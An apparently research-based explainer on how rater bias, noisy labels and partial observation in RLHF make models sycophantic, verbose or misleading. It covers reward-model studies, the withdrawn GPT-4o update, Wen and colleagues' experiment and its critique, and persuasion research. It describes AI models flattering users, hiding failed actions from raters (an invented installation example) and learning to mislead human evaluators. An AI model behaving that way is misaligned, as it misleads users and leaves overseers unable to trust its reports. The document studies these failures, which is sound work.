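| Wrong and long | 0 | 1.57 |
| Wrong and short | 0 | 0 |

L's weight on correctness is higher than R's, although the two are equally accurate. Random mistakes lower the fitted weight on correctness, just as a weak preference for correctness would. Most of L's mistakes follow a pattern that the length term accounts for, so they reduce the correctness weight less.

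L's bias does not reduce accuracy if an answer can be both right and long. Suppose the starting model produces the four kinds of answer equally often and β is 3. Training on R's reward makes 93% of answers right, while training on L's makes 98% right and 99% long. Readers may find so many long answers tiresome.

The bias does lower accuracy when the right answer is short and the wrong one is long. The right answer to some questions is just "no" or "nobody knows", while a wrong answer can run to several confident paragraphs. If the starting model gives each kind of answer half the time, training on L's reward with β at 3 cuts the share of right answers to 35%, because L's reward is 1.57 for the long wrong answer and 1.37 for the short right one. Training on R's reward raises the share to 93%.

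The damage therefore depends on the prompts and the starting model as well as on the rater.

### When training makes a behaviour more common

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia, gives a general rule for which behaviours grow. Take any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, such as agreeing with a false belief in the prompt. Let g be 1 for answers that show it and 0 for the rest. Since training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr)/Z, the share of answers with the behaviour changes by exactly

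change in share = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the starting policy's own answers to the prompt. It is positive if answers with the behaviour tend to have higher values of e^(βr) than answers without it. When optimisation is weak, the formula reduces to something easier to read:

change in share ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward with the behaviour − average reward without it)

Here p is the starting share. If a model agrees with a false belief in 20% of its answers, agreeing answers score 0.5 points more on average, and β is 0.5, the share rises by about 4 percentage points, to 24%. The term p(1 − p) is close to zero when the model almost never agrees, so training raises the share very little if the model already gives correct answers whatever the user believes.

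A behaviour can spread even if raters never noticed it. L's reward contains nothing about bullet points, but if the model's bulleted answers happen to be longer, training on L's reward will produce more bullet points.

The same rule applies to accuracy. Under L's weights, right answers outscore wrong ones on average by 1.37 + 1.57 × (share of right answers that are long − share of wrong answers that are long). With weak optimisation, accuracy falls only if wrong answers are long at least 87 percentage points more often than right ones. A real feature bias can therefore reduce accuracy on a narrow set of prompts, where length and error nearly always go together, even as overall accuracy rises.

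Shapira and colleagues derive a matching formula for best-of-N:

change in share = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

U is an answer's rank, the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher. Suppose half of the answers agree with the user and half correct them, and the average U is 0.6 for answers that agree and 0.4 for answers that correct. Picking the higher-scoring of two answers then raises the share that agree from 50% to 60%.

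The difference in average reward reliably predicts which way the model's behaviour will shift only when optimisation is weak, because under strong optimisation a few answers with extreme rewards can reverse the shift.

### Which comparisons create the reward gap

The next step is to trace the reward gap back to the raters. A comparison between two answers that both agree with the user may show which is better written, but it gives no direct evidence on whether agreeing beats correcting. Only mixed pairs, with one agreeing and one correcting answer, do that. Shapira and colleagues therefore define the raters' bias on a prompt as

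B = average over mixed pairs of log(P / (1 − P))

where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the raters' preferences fit the Bradley–Terry formula and the dataset is large enough, B equals the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers. A positive B means that weak optimisation will make the model agree more.

The same statistic also measures preference for length. L prefers the long answer 95% of the time when that answer is right and 55% of the time when it is wrong. The log odds are 2.94 and 0.20, which average to 1.57, the weight found above. R prefers the long answer 70% of the time when it is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong, so the log odds are 0.85 and −0.85, which average to zero.

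B can be positive even when raters favour neither side of an issue. They might favour agreement with a user who supports a tax as much as agreement with one who opposes it. Balancing the dataset between the two kinds of user would not remove the bias.

Training can reduce agreement even when raters prefer the agreeing answer in most mixed pairs, because B averages log odds, and one near-certain rejection can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine mixed pairs out of ten. In the tenth, the agreeing answer is dangerous, such as approval of a plan to stop taking a prescribed drug, and they choose it 1% of the time. The log odds are 0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.60 in the tenth. B is −0.09, so training will reduce agreement even though raters choose the agreeing answer in 54% of comparisons.

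Random error can undo this protection. With a flip rate of 0.1, the 60% preference becomes 58% and the 1% becomes 10.8%. The log odds are now 0.32 and −2.11, and B is +0.08. The flips favour neither kind of answer, but they change the direction of training because they shrink large reward gaps much more than small ones. Weak discrimination and bias therefore interact. Careless labelling can let a mild shared preference win where the raters' few strong objections would have held it back.

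Real preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Raters might prefer answer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and no set of scores can reproduce that. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which B is positive but the fitted reward favours correction. They also prove that B still gives the right direction if it is large enough compared with the fitting error. If the real and fitted preferences on mixed pairs all lie between 10% and 90%, and the fitted ones differ from the real ones by two percentage points on average, a B above 0.22 is enough, which corresponds to a steady preference of about 56% for agreement.

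### A test on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions to which a user has added a belief. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and says they think so but aren't sure. In other prompts, the user challenges the model's first answer by asking whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to put factual accuracy first. Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons and ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 answers.

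On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user had a higher average reward than answers that corrected the user. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer. On the remaining prompts, corrections had the higher average reward, so the typical prompt in this set would not train a model to be sycophantic.

The researchers then divided the prompts by the direction of the gap and applied best-of-N to answers from a different model. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a gap towards agreement and less sycophantic on the others. A model that other developers had trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its starting version.

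The best-of-N result confirms that the average gap predicts the effect of selection, even when the answers come from a model not used to measure the gap. It is weaker evidence that raters caused the gap, because nobody measured raters' preferences on these prompts. The instruction to support the user may also have produced warmer or longer answers. Shapira and colleagues did not control for warmth or length, so the reward models may have favoured style rather than agreement. At least one prompt, about a favourite colour, has no wrong answer to agree with.

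### Length in older and newer reward models

By 2024, several groups, including Singhal and colleagues, had documented length bias in reward models. Newer measurements show that the bias has changed direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem they had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a right answer of about 171 words, and a padded right answer averaging 477 words. A reward model with no length bias would choose the right answer over the wrong one equally often whether or not the right answer was padded.

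The oldest of the five, an OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but it usually chose the right answer when that answer was the padded one. On its own, the second result would look like mathematical ability, just as L looks accurate on pairs where the right answer is longer.

Several of the newer models had the opposite fault, choosing the right answer less often when it was padded and sometimes preferring a concise wrong one. Their developers had trained them on data selected to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected. If so, these models' bias against long answers came from the developers' choice of data rather than the raters' taste.

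A simple correlation between length and reward would have missed the change. On a general test set, one newer model, Skywork-Llama-8B, still tended to give longer answers higher rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.27 compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. Longer answers to everyday questions are often better, so we would expect some correlation even from a reward model that gives padded answers lower scores. The mathematics test avoids this problem by holding correctness fixed.

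The features that raters like are also hard to separate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that a reward model usually relies on several at once, so removing its preference for longer answers can make training favour sycophancy or expressed confidence more strongly.

### Sycophancy in reward models

In the best-known early study of sycophancy, published in 2024, Sharma and colleagues found the behaviour in all five AI assistants they tested. They also analysed human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, with truthfulness and other qualities held equal.

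Fein and colleagues measured the same preference in later reward models. For each reward model, they kept only the questions on which it gave the right answer the highest reward when the user expressed no opinion. They then added a suggestion from the user, sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Ideally, a reward model would favour the user's suggestion every time it was right and never when it was wrong.

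The measures used earlier for raters apply here too. Agreeing with a user who is right counts as a true positive, and agreeing with one who is wrong counts as a false positive.

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong user | Sides with a right user | J | d-prime | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | −0.03 | −0.08 | −0.30 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 0.41 | 1.17 | −0.41 |
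| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 0.59 | 1.74 | −0.37 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 0.72 | 2.46 | −0.51 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 0.41 | 2.44 | −1.43 |

The two models with the highest rates of false agreement fail for different reasons. AllenAI-Llama-8B has almost the same d-prime as Skywork-Qwen-8B, the least sycophantic of the five, so it distinguishes right suggestions from wrong ones about as well. But its criterion is far more lenient, and it agrees with the user in more than half of the cases where the user is wrong. DeBERTa cannot distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones. It switches away from its own correct answer about 40% of the time even when the user endorses that answer, so its 63% false agreement rate reflects unstable judgment as much as deference.

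A policy trained against the reward model AllenAI-Llama-8B would learn to side with users, while one trained against DeBERTa would get little information about when to do so. The two reward models look alike when each is summarised by a single sycophancy rate.

These figures describe reward models, and Fein and colleagues did not trace the preference to particular ratings. They also tested only questions with a known answer, but much of the sycophancy people complain about is praise and reassurance on matters without one.

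### Users who rate answers to their own questions

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might prefer an answer that agrees with a mistaken user. The rater may recognise the mistake but find the answer kinder or more supportive, or may hold the same false belief and think the answer is right.

The second reason leads Shapira and colleagues to predict that reward models will be more sycophantic when the ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts than when they come from others. They call this the author-coupling conjecture, and they did not test it. People who write a prompt and then rate the answers always share the beliefs expressed in it, while separate raters often don't. The conjecture matters because users of a deployed product rate answers to their own prompts, and companies can collect those ratings far more cheaply than they can pay independent raters.

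*From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), provides the closest evidence, drawn from three sets of human choices. In HH-RLHF, paid crowdworkers chose the more helpful response from the point of view of the person asking. In Chatbot Arena, a public website, users voted on responses to their own prompts. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries chose among four responses for a project on differing values.

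A language model rated each response on a seven-point scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly validating it. In one check, its judgments matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples. The gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
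|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Gap, low-stakes claims | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
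| Gap, high-stakes claims | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

Overall, the users and the paid crowdworkers both preferred the more agreeable response 59% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 52% for Community Alignment. Part of this preference is harmless or even desirable, since it is large for valid factual claims, where agreeing is correct. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims could still teach a reward model to reward agreement in general.

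The groups differ more where agreement would be wrong. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as a user's unfair account of a quarrel, the gap was 23.4 points among Chatbot Arena users and 3.4 points among the crowdworkers. As the stakes rose, the Arena users preferred validation more and the crowdworkers preferred it less. One would expect both patterns if people want support for their own side when the matter is personal and important to them.

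Differences between the datasets may also explain these patterns. Chatbot Arena usually compares responses from two different models, and a voter might prefer the more agreeable model for some other reason. The topics and instructions differ too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report categories with more than 100 comparisons. If the category for invalid moral claims is near that minimum, each figure has a margin of error of about 13 points. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers also played the part of a user, so that dataset is a poor example of independent rating. A proper test would give the same pairs of responses to the people who wrote the prompts and to people who didn't.

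### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case of user ratings making a model sycophantic is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

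According to that account, the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable responses. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said more simply that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

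This fits the rule about average rewards, because when a developer adds two reward signals together, their gaps also add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agreeing with a user's false belief scores 0.3 points lower than correcting it on the primary signal, and 0.5 points higher on the signal from users. If the developer multiplies the user signal by a weight w, the total gap is −0.3 + 0.5w. Training then reduces sycophancy when w is below 0.6 and increases it when w is above 0.6. A signal that is safe and informative at one weight can therefore make the model more sycophantic at a slightly higher one. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

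OpenAI's pre-deployment tests did not stop the release, and none of them checked for sycophancy. The company gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but those users were likely to share whatever preference had shaped the thumbs-up data. The trial therefore had the same weakness as testing a reward model on choices from the raters who trained it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the results from users were good.

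OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the user ratings, so it is still unknown how much the thumbs-up data contributed. OpenAI also said that the memory feature, which gives the model information about the user, sometimes made sycophancy worse. In later work that supports this possibility, Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short user profile before a prompt, and 14 language models agreed inappropriately about 7 points more often on average, with no further training. OpenAI's case shows that a developer can release a sycophantic model while its user metrics look good.

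### How much sycophancy comes from ratings

The most direct experiment on how a judge's preference affects a trained model used AI judges in place of human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic responses. For each value, they used the language model Claude Opus to generate two sets of judging criteria, one that emphasised the value and one that favoured its opposite. They then used GRPO to train a three-billion-parameter language model on each set.

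After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately more often when the judge used the emphasised criteria than when it used the opposite ones, for all 20 values. The average rates were 39.9% and 36.9%, and the gap had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3 points. When the researchers picked 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions. Although the researchers did not mention sycophancy when they requested the criteria, those for social harmony included an instruction to reward responses that avoid contentious corrections, even when the user is factually wrong.

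A judge's preference does affect the model's behaviour, but the effect was small in this experiment, even though the experimenters had searched for values that would produce it. The model already agreed inappropriately in more than a third of cases under either set of criteria.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found a similar pattern in models that developers had trained for general use. They ran three sycophancy tests on three open models with three to eight billion parameters, testing the copies released after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

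| Test | Model | Before preference training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a right answer under pressure | SmolLM3 3B | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Agrees with the user's opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Protects the user's self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 76.6% | 74.2% |
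| | OLMo 3 7B | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Most of the increase on the third test came when the models learned to imitate example answers. One of the largest later increases, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on the second test, came from a stage in which programs instead of raters check the answers.

These results are compatible with those of Shapira and colleagues. If reward models favour agreement on only a minority of prompts, preference training should raise sycophancy on some tests and lower it on others. Yang and colleagues also found that, in the preference data for all three models, the chosen responses were on average closer than the rejected ones to an internal pattern that the researchers associate with sycophancy. The data do push the models towards sycophancy, but weakly compared with what the models have already learned.

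Raters may still be partly responsible for the earlier stage. Larger models that had been through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so the smaller models could have picked up a rater preference from those answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not trace this, because the makers of the larger models do not publish their training data. Their finding also comes from small models trained on fixed sets of comparisons, and it does not rule out a larger effect where a company continually trains on its own users' approval.

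## What gets rewarded when raters cannot tell right from wrong

Weak discrimination and bias can do more damage together than either does alone. If a rater reliably recognises right answers, a preference for long or confident ones does little harm, because the rater still makes most choices based on correctness. But a rater who cannot tell which answer is right will choose based on that preference instead.

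The reward fitted earlier to raters R and L had weight a on correctness and weight b on length. Now let b be the weight on appeal, meaning any property other than quality that raters like.

A right but plain answer scores a, and a wrong but appealing one scores b, so the wrong answer scores higher when a is less than b. The next table varies only the rater's ability to recognise right answers and keeps b at 0.41. With this mild bias, a rater choosing between two equally correct answers picks the more appealing one 60% of the time. The last column assumes that the starting model gives right plain answers and wrong appealing ones equally often, and that β is 3.

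| Right answer chosen, both equally appealing | a | Right plain answer chosen over wrong appealing one | Right answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 86% | 99.5% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 61% | 79% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 45% | 35% |
| 50% | 0.00 | 40% | 23% |

The same bias costs almost nothing in the top row, but in the bottom row it more than halves the model's accuracy.

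Misclicks alone would not produce this reversal, because they only weaken preferences. For a to fall while b stays the same, something has to make correctness in particular hard to judge. Time pressure and lack of expertise both do this, because checking a claim takes time and knowledge, while anyone can see at a glance that an answer is long or confident.

How much discrimination a developer needs from raters therefore depends on how biased they are. Suppose a rater can tell which answer is right in a share k of pairs, and otherwise picks the more appealing answer 60% of the time. When the right answer is the less appealing one, the rater chooses it with probability k + 0.4 × (1 − k), which is above one half if k is above one sixth. If the rater instead always picked the more appealing answer when unable to tell, k would have to be above one half.

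Appeal can also be useful evidence of correctness. If right answers are usually more appealing, a rater who goes by appeal will mostly choose correctly. But training can weaken that link, because a model can learn to make wrong answers appealing too.

### Length bias when labels turn to noise

In the experiments with known shares of the HH-RLHF labels flipped, Wu also measured the correlation between each reward model's scores and response length. It was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with 10% or 20% of the labels flipped, and 0.29 with 30% flipped.

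With 50% of the labels flipped, so that they carry no information, Wu reports a correlation of 0.39 and describes the whole change as a rise from 0.16 to 0.39, but these numbers are different measures. The 0.16 is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, while the 0.39 is a rank correlation, which measures only whether longer responses tend to rank higher. The Pearson correlation at 50% was 0.15, slightly lower than with the original labels. Like-for-like comparisons therefore show that length bias grew as flips increased to 30%, and that a reward model trained on pure noise still ranked responses partly by length.

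No rater became more biased in this experiment. Flips weaken the evidence for length and quality alike, so they don't directly explain why length gained influence. Perhaps a reward model can learn to detect length from very little evidence but needs much more to learn what makes an answer good. That could explain the rise up to 30%, but not the result at 50%. At that level nothing in the labels favours long responses, so the preference must come from the reward model itself, perhaps from its earlier training on text. Wu did not test either explanation.

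Even small score differences that favour longer answers can matter. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so it would favour long answers however small the differences. In policy training with a fixed β, tiny differences would have little effect unless the training software enlarged them, as GRPO does when it divides by the standard deviation.

### Confident wording and missed errors

People, too, rely on surface features when correctness is hard to check. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) had one group of crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in 900 outputs, mostly from 2023 language models. A separate group gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information in the request lowered it much less.

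This suggests that a was small in those overall scores, but the experiment may understate it because the error marks also came from crowdworkers. If they missed many factual errors, the link between errors and scores would look weaker than it was.

A further experiment shows that crowdworkers missed many factual errors. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer either cautiously or assertively, without showing the crowdworkers these instructions, and checked 300 of the outputs themselves for each kind of error. The crowdworkers underestimated the share of outputs containing a factual error by about 16 percentage points for ordinary outputs, 22 for assertive ones and 5 for cautious ones. The cautious outputs contained fewer factual errors than the ordinary ones, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more.

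These figures don't show whether assertive wording makes raters worse at telling true claims from false ones (a lower d-prime) or more willing to accept any claim (a more lenient criterion). Either would put a cautious right answer at a disadvantage against an assertive wrong one. Comparing the two answers directly would not cancel the leniency, because it depends on how each answer is worded.

Asking raters to judge accuracy separately may not fully solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some outputs that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly gave these low overall scores, but also marked them as containing more factual errors, even though the instructions had told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Their poor general impression seems to have affected their judgment of accuracy.

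Overall quality scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. Raters may reward assertive wording, or better answers may also sound more assertive. Llama 2 13B, a model trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models with similar quality scores. Hosking and colleagues call this only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models also differed in other ways.

### Raters who see only part of the work

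A rater may also be unable to judge an output because they cannot see the relevant evidence. An AI agent might search the web or run commands on a computer, while the rater sees only its final report or a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this mathematically. In its model, the rater sees part of the work, forms a belief about what probably happened, and estimates the work's value by averaging over the possibilities. The rater then chooses between two pieces of work according to the Bradley–Terry formula.

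Standard training treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything, so it fits a reward equal to the work's apparent value. The overestimation error is the amount by which apparent value exceeds true value, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two ways in which a trained policy can be worse than the best possible one.

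- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the best policy, and a higher average apparent value.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the best policy, but a lower average true value.

The word "deceptive" doesn't imply intent here, since the definition refers only to the rater's estimates and the true values.

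In an invented example of deceptive inflation, an agent tries to install a program and fails. Reporting the failure is worth −5 to the user, and hiding it is worth −6, because the user then also lacks the error message. When the log shows no error, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried, and never trying is worth 0. The rater therefore values that log at −1.2, which is better than −5, so training favours hiding the failure. Training would favour reporting it only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above 83%.

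Overjustification happens when the rater trusts the agent too little. Suppose the installation succeeds, which is worth 10, but the log is empty because it shows only errors. If the rater thinks there is only a 40% chance that the agent did the work, the apparent value is 4. A long report would prove the success, but having to read it reduces the value to the user by 2, so both the apparent and true values are 8. Training then favours the long report, although success without a report was worth more. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

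They prove that at least one of these failures must occur if training produces a policy with the highest apparent value but not the highest true value, and the truly best policy has a lower apparent value. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, and that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. Compared with the truly best policy, the trained one has a higher apparent value and a lower true value, so the gap between its two values is larger. That gap equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, so either overestimation has gone up, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimation has gone down, which is overjustification.

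The raters in this theory go wrong because they don't know how often the model hides failures, not because they are careless or prefer irrelevant features. A perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how the policy behaved would estimate its average value correctly. In practice, training keeps changing the policy, so a belief that was accurate at the start may become inaccurate.

Lang and colleagues tested the theory with simulated raters and simple installation tasks. The agent's behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted in the task where it could hide errors, and did so with four exceptions in the task where it could write a long log.

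The researchers also found that even a developer who knew the raters' beliefs exactly could not always learn from the ratings what the raters value. For example, if a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent chose to suppress errors, no comparison can show how the rater values each case separately. Taking the simulated rater's beliefs into account produced the best policy in three of four cases where standard training had failed, but the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. Developers don't normally know what their raters believe, and this study had no human raters.

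### Human raters before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on human feedback makes it better at misleading real people. The study used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Both models had about seven billion parameters.

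For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, a general one trained on users' votes on Chatbot Arena and a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they used an automatic check that approved any program passing the two simplest unit tests. They chose this check because their evaluators typically tested a program with two or three simple cases. Its verdicts correlated with human ratings at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's ratings. True correctness correlated with human ratings at only 0.49.

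The researchers then drew 250 questions for each task. They recruited 35 people from the freelance platform Upwork to judge the reading answers and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. The Upwork evaluators had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

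| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Evaluators' error rate, before training | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate, after training | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
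| False positive rate, after training | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

To make the false positive rates comparable, Wen and colleagues calculated them only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

The error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. If half of the model's answers were right, this error rate would correspond to a J of −0.17, and a developer who rewarded the approved answers would be training the model to give wrong ones. With 250 judgments, the margin of error is about six points, so the true rate may be only slightly above 50%. Before training, the evaluators were already wrong on the reading task more than 40% of the time.

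The evaluators were no less careful with the trained model's outputs. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after training. Between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the setup, made more errors after training, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible people.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead of a stand-in for human judgment. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

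### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the setup produced much of this result. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but they object that the experiment gives little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF.

Inspection of the code showed that neither reward model for the reading task ever received the passage. During training, each received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, so it could score how convincing the argument sounded but couldn't check it against the text.

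The policy also lacked information. Passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, but the software cut them to fewer than 500. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the two versions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough to determine the right answer. GPT-4o could do the task well, since it could answer 92% to 95% of the questions from the full passages, but no human checked its judgments about the shortened passages.

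When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training with the general reward model, reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original study. The trained policy chose the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. Such a policy will be right about half the time, whatever the questions are.

They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Their published training curves show a larger gain, from 36% to 70%. The reward also rose, so in this version training made the model better at the task.

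To isolate the effect of the missing text, they removed it again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which is good evidence that the model needed the text to improve. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the new model or the added reasoning must have removed the decline seen in the original setup. This conflicts with the critics' summary, which attributes the whole problem to the missing text.

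Wen and colleagues replied that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model. They argued that people with limited time can't check a long document for every answer, and that judges in earlier research on supervising AI also lacked the full text. They added that shortening inputs is common in training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long documents even if the leading laboratories can. They still claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

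Their point about limited time is reasonable, since an evaluator reading at an ordinary speed could get through only about a fifth of a typical passage in three minutes. But a hurried evaluator can still look up a quotation, which the reward model could not do. Chandna and colleagues also note that the judges in the earlier research had other aids for checking arguments. The original paper didn't mention that the reward model never saw the passage, so readers had no reason to think the setup was unusual.

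The critics' evidence has large gaps. They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether evaluators would approve more wrong answers from the corrected model. They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, which also lacked the passage and produced the 58.5% error rate. For programming, they found that the software cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, but they did not rerun the training.

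### Discrimination in the rater and in the reward model

The dispute shows that good raters are not enough. Even if the raters had read every passage and always chosen the right answer, a reward model that never saw the passages would have had to predict their choices from the arguments alone. It could have learned to recognise right answers only to the extent that they tend to come with better arguments. The fitted a could therefore be close to zero even though the raters' own a was very high, and b would then determine most of the reward.

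Hiring better raters, as a developer might do after seeing a trained model mislead people, would have helped very little here. The developer could locate the problem by having the raters and the reward model judge the same set of outputs, whose correct answers are known. If the raters have a J of 0.6 and the reward model has a J of 0.1, most of the discrimination is lost after the ratings are collected. If both have a J of 0.1, the developer has to look at the raters or at what they can see.

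The policy also lacked information, and even a perfect reward cannot teach a model to answer new questions about text it hasn't seen. Such a model can still learn to argue more convincingly, so appeal is the only part of the reward it can reliably raise. Chandna and colleagues restored the text to the policy and the reward model together, so their results don't show how much each model's missing text contributed. Giving the full passage to the policy alone would help to separate the two effects. If accuracy still failed to rise, the reward model's lack of the full passage would be enough to explain the original result.

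Wen and colleagues' models did improve in a control experiment that trained them on true correctness, so at least some improvement was possible when the reward identified right outputs.

The programming result depends less on this argument, because it involved no learned reward model and most problem descriptions reached the policy intact. Its reward was weak in a different way, since it could not distinguish a correct program from a wrong one that passed the two simplest tests. In the study of leaky test suites described earlier, Zhang found that wrong programs of this kind did not become more common during training. Wen and colleagues found that the evaluators became more likely to approve wrong programs, which can happen even if wrong programs don't become more common.

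The critique does not change the finding that human evaluators approved more wrong outputs after training in all three setups. It is still uncertain whether the same effect would occur if a developer gave the policy and the reward model adequate information.

### More persuasive models

The models in that dispute are small and old by 2026 standards. Newer ones can answer more questions correctly, which gives a reward model more right answers to reinforce. They are also much better at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) had people discuss British policy questions in writing with either an AI system or a human persuader. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had prepared in advance and could earn bonuses.

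The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they gave. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human message lengths and writing speeds, they made about 12, and their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. People's ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale.

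Accuracy had far less influence on what people thought. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as closely associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. In terms of the reward formula, these people gave a lot of weight to the number of claims and almost none to whether the claims were true.

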